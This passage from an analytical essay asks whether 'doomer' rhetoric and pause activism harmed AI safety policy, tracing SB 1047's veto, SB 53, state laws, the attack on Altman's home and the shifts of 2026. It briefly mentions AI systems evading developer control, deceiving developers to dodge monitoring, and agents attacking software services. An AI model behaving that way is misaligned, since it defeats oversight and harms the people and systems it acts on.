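Her theory fits what Ellen wrote about Kirchner and the document police found, which gave extinction as a reason for killing. Tech Policy Press makes a related argument about Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who justified nearly 20 years of bombings as necessary to save humanity from a technological disaster. But if Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, the warnings may have given his illness a subject without causing the attack. Transformer also points out that decades of stark warnings about the climate have not led to the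 violence against oil executives that this theory might predict.

Weiss-Blatt's argument applies to anyone who predicts extinction, including people in the industry. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* found Altman's appeal for calm hollow because he had spent a decade raising the alarm himself. Many people who cheered the attack online did not seem worried about extinction. Transformer compared them with the admirers of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive, and suggested they were angry at powerful companies.

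Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that these groups should not all be treated as one, because people who want to destroy technology by force are clearly different from people who want to regulate or pause it. He advised officials and companies to engage with anti-AI groups because people who feel ignored can become resentful, and a few may turn to violence. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on such groups merely because they exist.

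Elmore said PauseAI US was being "really smeared with a connection to this event". She noted that Moreno-Gama had used the global group's public server, which her organisation does not run, and had gone no further towards becoming a volunteer. She expects the public to learn the difference between peaceful campaigners and violent individuals as AI becomes a bigger political issue. That may happen, but not in time to help a policy group that is meeting a senator next week.

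PauseAI argues that it makes violence less likely, because without peaceful movements frightened people would act alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said it was important to "give people something other than violence to do". The two incidents give this argument little support. Moreno-Gama had access to a peaceful group for two years but did not take part in its campaigns. Kirchner had helped organise protests and co-founded a group, and his colleagues still came to fear him. However, if protest has kept other people from violence, nobody would have heard about them.

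### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. After he was hired, clips surfaced of a podcast in which Sherman, a podcaster and former television producer, said the right response to the AI race was to go to AI laboratories around the country and "burn them down". The centre said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman told Transformer he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the danger.

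This is a documented case of a policy group being harmed by someone else's rhetoric. The centre lost its new director of public engagement and had to disown him publicly. Although it broke with him quickly, Tan still quoted the remark after the attack on Altman's home as the words of the centre's "national spokesperson" and left out that the centre had dropped him.

The episode supports Leicht's fear that opponents will use one person's words against a whole organisation. But the centre chose to hire Sherman, and the words came from a podcast, not a march. A policy group with no ties to PauseAI could make the same mistake. Transformer also doesn't report that any official trusted the centre less as a result.

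### Effects on officials and policy groups

Law enforcement officials condemned the attack without criticising safety policy. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said violence could not be "the norm for expressing disagreement". Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, complained of "incendiary rhetoric" about AI but did not say whose. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if they found that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy. Neither Krishnan nor Jenkins mentioned a safety bill in the remarks the Inquirer quoted.

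Legislators' reactions matter more for the charge against pause activism, but there is little evidence about them. The Inquirer and Goldman mention no legislator who cancelled a meeting, withdrew support or dropped a proposal because of the attack. Both articles appeared within a week of it, though, so they could not report what legislators did in May or June. An aide who quietly stopped answering a think tank's emails would also be unlikely to tell a reporter. The lack of reported cases therefore does not show that no policy group lost access.

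Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, so she was in a good position to notice a sudden change. She complained to Goldman about reporters' questions and about being smeared, but in the remarks Goldman quotes she does not say that anyone refused to see her.

Politicians' later actions make a large public retreat unlikely. ControlAI's count of British supporters rose between February and early May 2026 and had not fallen by the end of July. This is weak evidence about the attack's effect, because a politician who regretted signing might not ask to be removed. Bernie Sanders's actions are stronger evidence. He met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, Krishnan blamed their book for the firebombing two months later, and Sanders still introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September. But Sanders has little reason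 to fear criticism from technology investors, and a more cautious senator might have reacted differently.

Safety groups quickly distanced themselves from the violence. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published on the day of the attack, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". The institute is PauseAI's largest funder, so it had a particular reason to be clear. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, told the Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. He added that preventing radicalisation needed "an active, ongoing effort" because people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action.

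Neither of them asked policy groups to cut ties with lawful pause campaigners, which Leicht had recommended before the attack. PauseAI later called for a calmer debate in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which urged its supporters to act in good faith and build cooperation on "solutions not despair".

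## Whether safety policies were lost because of the doomer image

Nobody has identified a bill that failed because of the attack on Altman's home, but safety advocates had suffered several defeats before it. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that some advocates had worked on for most of the year. In 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and the American and British governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Opponents called the advocates doomers during these fights, and also during several that the advocates won.

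### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for the largest AI models, which cost more than $100 million to train and take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), their developers would have had to:

- be able to shut a model down completely before they began training it
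- publish a safety protocol and follow it
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue them
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm"

Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model committing crimes with little human oversight. The legislature's opening findings mention weapons but not extinction. Nate Soares has described the bill as more or less a demand for annual safety reports, but that description omits its toughest provision, the ban on releasing a model that was too dangerous.

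### Who called it a doomer bill

One of SB 1047's sponsors was the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, and opponents emphasised this. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the centre had drafted the bill "in all but name". According to Ball, when ChatGPT came out, "almost all the groups doing policy work on AI were led by doomers". His examples included the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that holds no protests. Reason ran an article titled *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, and the newsletter From the New World called the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence".

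Another issue of From the New World came closest to blaming pause campaigners. It argued that the AI safety movement wanted to pause AI research and was hiding this by presenting SB 1047 as a bill about bioterrorism. As evidence, it quoted MIRI's statement that many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". A group that openly wanted a shutdown gave an opponent a reason to distrust a moderate bill, just as Anton Leicht fears. Soares could reply that the quotation would have been harmless if those people had said in public what they believed.

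Most California legislators did not turn against AI safety, although the same writer claimed that many lawmakers had done so within six months of the bill's introduction. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that it passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. The bill failed because the governor vetoed it, so whether the doomer image contributed depends on what influenced him.

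### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict rules to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He did not mention extinction, doomers or activists.

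Newsom's stated reasons may not have been the real ones. Astral Codex Ten points out that hardly anyone in the debate wanted the bill to cover small models, and opponents had demanded guarantees that it wouldn't. Newsom had been more direct two weeks earlier at a conference run by the software company Salesforce. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He added that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

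Members of Congress had been pressing that distinction on California officials all summer. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Wiener that his bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". A week later she and seven other California Democrats made the same complaint to Newsom. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they also wrote that methods for assessing AI risks were still at an early stage, that developers could not control what people did with openly released models, and that the bill would put California's economy at risk. Industry groups were blunter about the hypothetical risks, and NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical".

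The sense that SB 1047 dealt with speculative dangers therefore probably hurt it. This supports critics of extinction talk, but it is much weaker evidence against pause activism. Lofgren thought the science was immature, a view she could have held even if PauseAI had never existed. Neither Newsom's message nor Roll Call's account of the letter mentions a protest or a demand for a pause. Some opponents had reasons unrelated to the field's image. Mark Surman, the president of the open-source developer Mozilla, supported AI regulation but told Roll Call that the bill would make developers liable for harm done with versions of their models that others had modified.

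Industry influence is another likely cause. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 on lobbying California officials about SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. One of them, Ron Conway, lobbied against SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* adds that Andreessen's firm a16z had hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist. These last two accounts favour the bill, and neither shows that the donations changed Newsom's decision.

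A bill as demanding as SB 1047 could easily have failed without the doomer label, as a rough comparison with Newsom's treatment of other technology bills suggests. He twice vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reports that in 2025 he vetoed a bill meant to make companion chatbots safer for young people, after the industry campaigned against it. Neither bill was about human extinction. The industry does not always win, though, since he also signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children despite opposition from technology trade groups.

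After the veto, Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". That was Andreessen's view of the decision, and Newsom had said nearly the opposite at the Salesforce conference. According to the Los Angeles Times, Newsom said there that he and many others shared some of the "more extreme concerns" about AI and that he felt a duty to deal with them.

### Whether the bill was too modest

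Soares instead concludes from the veto that SB 1047 was so modest that politicians took it for ordinary regulation. But the House Democrats had connected the bill with existential risk and cited this as a reason to oppose it. Blunter language would have strengthened that objection unless it persuaded them that the risk was real.

The friend of Soares's who helped draft SB 1047 has moved a little towards his view. When well-known people praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book in 2025, the friend admitted to MIRI that the praise was "slightly breaking" their idea of what was politically acceptable. They still doubted that the bill should have been bolder, because plain speaking that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

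### Washington and London in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Republicans had promised in their platform to revoke the AI order, on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. Since Trump was revoking so many of Biden's orders, he did not need a particular dislike of AI safety advocates to revoke this one.

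Leicht thinks safety policy was in the worst possible position between the parties, because Republicans linked it closely enough with Democrats to retaliate against it, but no notable Democrat had campaigned on it. When the new vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, few Democrats objected.

Vance's phrase was dismissive, and advocates could reasonably think it reflected the doomer image. A few months later, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He took the question seriously and doubted a pause for a strategic reason. Rivalry with China would be an obstacle to a pause no matter how respectable its supporters were.

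The doomer image also explains the renaming of the two institutes poorly. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on the most serious risks and not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used to justify censorship and regulation, and told the centre to study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The work that both governments disowned mattered more to the doomers' critics than to the doomers. By specifying "demonstrable" risks, Lutnick did repeat the objection that Newsom and Lofgren had raised, and in Washington that standard could count against research on loss of control. In London the institute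 went on studying systems that might escape human control, and its warnings later helped to change Andy Burnham's mind.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, used the label most openly. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that in November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion from a few donors to hundreds of groups and called them a "top down" movement. He also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

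The poll cannot support his conclusion, because the two countries differ in many ways besides what Dustin Moskovitz funds. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. Open Philanthropy answered that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

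Sacks's attack supports part of the charge. He was a powerful official, and he grouped think tanks, bloggers and campaigners into one suspect network. Leicht had predicted that such officials would dismiss public concern as manufactured. But Sacks was also a venture capitalist who had long wanted light regulation, so he may have chosen the label to suit his policy. He also blamed donors, as congressional critics had done since 2023. Even so, Republicans in Congress still took on people those donors funded. In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon Institute fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

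The industry also prepared to punish individual legislators. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of super PACs with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored a bill on transparency and incident reporting, the kind of rule the governance side prefers. The group targeted him even though his proposal was moderate, but it might have fought even harder against a sponsor who wanted a ban.

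### The Senate vote and the state laws

In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The House passed a ten-year ban as part of a large budget bill. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz, who led the effort, but then withdrew her support, saying the compromise did not protect children, musicians and conservatives well enough. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

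This was the field's biggest win of the year in Washington, but the vote count overstates senators' opposition to the ban. Once the deal had collapsed, Cruz and other senators who had wanted to keep the ban voted to remove it. The senators who defeated the ban mostly talked about child safety, artists' rights and the powers of states. Safety groups therefore had allies whom nobody called doomers. PauseAI's involvement evidently did not frighten those allies away, although few of them may have noticed it.

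California is a closer comparison, because the same senator and governor tried again. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener turned their advice into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes it as narrower than SB 1047 and "light-touch". The law centres on transparency and requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not set a standard they must meet.

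| Measure | Main duties for the largest developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Shutdown ability, yearly audits, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
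| SB 315, Illinois | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The youth group Encode and the progressive group Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, but the Center for AI Safety, the sponsor most associated with the doomer image, did not sponsor SB 53. Nobody can say how much its absence mattered to SB 53's passage, because Wiener had also dropped the ban on dangerous releases and the requirement to be able to shut models down, and he had the governor's own experts behind him. The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 doesn't show a new consensus on the version described here, because it came before the amendments of July 2025.

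Wiener kept the subject that critics had called science fiction, AI escaping control. The July draft counted the ability to "evade the control" of a developer or user as a dangerous capability. It would also have required companies to report a model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring. This suggests that the duties and liability in SB 1047 had caused more trouble than the idea of AI escaping control.

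Dean Ball's reaction to the veto supports the same conclusion. A few weeks after calling most of the field doomers, he described the safety movement as a "long-term friend" of people who want technological progress. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as audits, transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 included two of them. If an opponent can call the field's leaders doomers and still help make its moderate proposals respectable, the label does less damage than its tone suggests. But Ball is only one person, and he was unusually interested in the details.

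New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), a report by The Paypers. Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers. SB 1047 had included a similar requirement two years earlier.

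Early in 2025, Leicht advised safety advocates to stay out of such fights. He expected state laws to do little good and to give opponents new grounds for attack, whether or not activists took part. The backlash came in December, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Even so, the advocates now had three laws of the kind they had sought since 2023, and had won them while their public image was under heavy attack.

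### How slowing down entered ordinary politics in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic formally endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This was a smaller request than the six-month halt the Future of Life Institute demanded in 2023.

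Jack Clark also signed, which put him publicly behind preparations for a slowdown. This does not contradict his earlier doubts about a worldwide shutdown, or about how warnings of godlike AI sound to officials.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September sped up the debate. Coxon said AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", and a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction at more than 10 per cent. Within a week, Sam Altman had postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, citing "everything happening with safety", and Dario Amodei had written that the industry should slow down. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) recount these events with dismay in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, calling the mood "mass panic". They suspect that the companies, which were spending heavily, had financial reasons to want a slowdown. They think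 Amodei's proposal that the biggest firms coordinate their pace would create a cartel.

Unlike Politico's sources in 2023, Wimbish and Dayen suspect the people raising the alarm of self-interest more than of eccentricity. The digital rights group Fight for the Future made a similar argument in *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). It announced that "doomerism" was going mainstream and told Congress to regulate strictly without doing "whatever the AI bros tell them to". The group, which is from outside the safety field, accepted the danger but distrusted the industry figures warning about it. Independent policy groups might benefit from that distrust if officials look for experts without ties to a company.

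Trump initially took the opposite view, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

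His policy had changed less than his tone. But his tone softened during the weeks when the pause movement was growing fastest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that louder activism makes officials stop listening. His remaining conditions concerned China and the burden of regulation, and more polite campaigning would not have removed either.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates backed by safety advocates' money had still done well, while the industry's campaign groups had done poorly. Strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Candidates could clearly support safety rules without ruining their chances. The result is weaker evidence about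 demands for a halt, because voters had heard much more about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The practical effect was tiny, but the head of a leading company had now voluntarily paused part of his company's work.

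The "doomer" label was still in use on 1 December, when Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, mocked campaigners for modelling themselves on the anti-nuclear protests of the late 1970s and 1980s. He called them the "most dogmatic opponents" of AI. His magazine, the conservative *National Review*, illustrated the article with a photograph of people outside OpenAI's offices calling for a pause. Politico's long features of 2023 had included no such protesters. Rothman used "doomer" for people who want to freeze AI development, a narrower meaning than Ball or Sacks had given it. If other critics adopt that usage, policy groups will find it easier to avoid the label, though they could lose that advantage if the freeze campaign becomes the public face of the whole field.

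### What changed people's minds

Progress in AI, and the accidents that came with it, probably did the most to change public opinion in 2026. The public had known since the 2023 extinction statement that insiders were worried, but it had lacked an example. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked two software services, RubyGems and Hugging Face, which made it easier for people to picture AI systems out of control.

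The insiders still mattered because they explained what the accidents meant. If someone at PauseAI had posted Coxon's thread word for word, it would have reached far fewer people. Coxon had given up a job at Anthropic, so critics could not easily accuse him of ignorance.

Campaigners deserve little credit for the sudden change in September, since their own surge of recruits came after it, but they deserve more for what politicians did next. ControlAI had already drafted Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence when Coxon resigned, and Yudkowsky and Soares had met Bernie Sanders seven months before he introduced his own bill. Legislators who wanted to respond quickly had proposals ready because people had written them when they seemed hopeless.

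In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) gives more of the credit to ordinary conversation, describing a "cascading shift in attitudes" as more people spoke up about their fears. He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, and his essay urges readers to speak up, so he has a reason to think it works. It is also unclear whether speaking up came before the change in attitudes, since the news may have already alarmed people. He admits that most people who think AI is advancing dangerously fast do not yet consider it extremely important.

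### What a fair test would need

The doomer image caused SB 1047's defeat only if a similar bill without that image would have become law, which Newsom's other vetoes make doubtful. SB 53 passed, but nobody knows whether a less controversial field would have won audits and liability as well, or whether a field without any campaigners would have won nothing. Activism could also have lost the policy groups support in one office and gained them support in another, in which case the list of laws would look as if activism had no effect.

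A fair test would compare two groups of officials who differed only in what they knew about pause activists. A think tank with a real connection to a pause campaign could write to congressional offices about a testing rule and mention the connection in a randomly chosen half of the letters. If 30 per cent of offices normally agreed to a meeting and mentioning the connection cut this to 20 per cent, the think tank would need about 290 offices in each half to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Congress has 535 members, so even writing to all of them would fall slightly short. State legislatures would be a better place to run the test because they have more than 7,000 members in total and pass most of the laws in question.

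Even a successful experiment of this kind would measure only the harm from a known connection, and would miss any benefit from protests that made officials want to meet a think tank. To capture both, researchers would have to compare places that had a protest with similar places that didn't, where the difference arose for reasons unrelated to politics. Economists studied the American Tea Party this way by comparing areas where it rained on the day of its first big rallies with areas that stayed dry. They could do the same for AI once pause protests take place in enough towns at once. They would then have to follow the same bills for a year or more and record amendments as well as votes, because an official who distrusts a bill's supporters may quietly weaken it and still vote for it.
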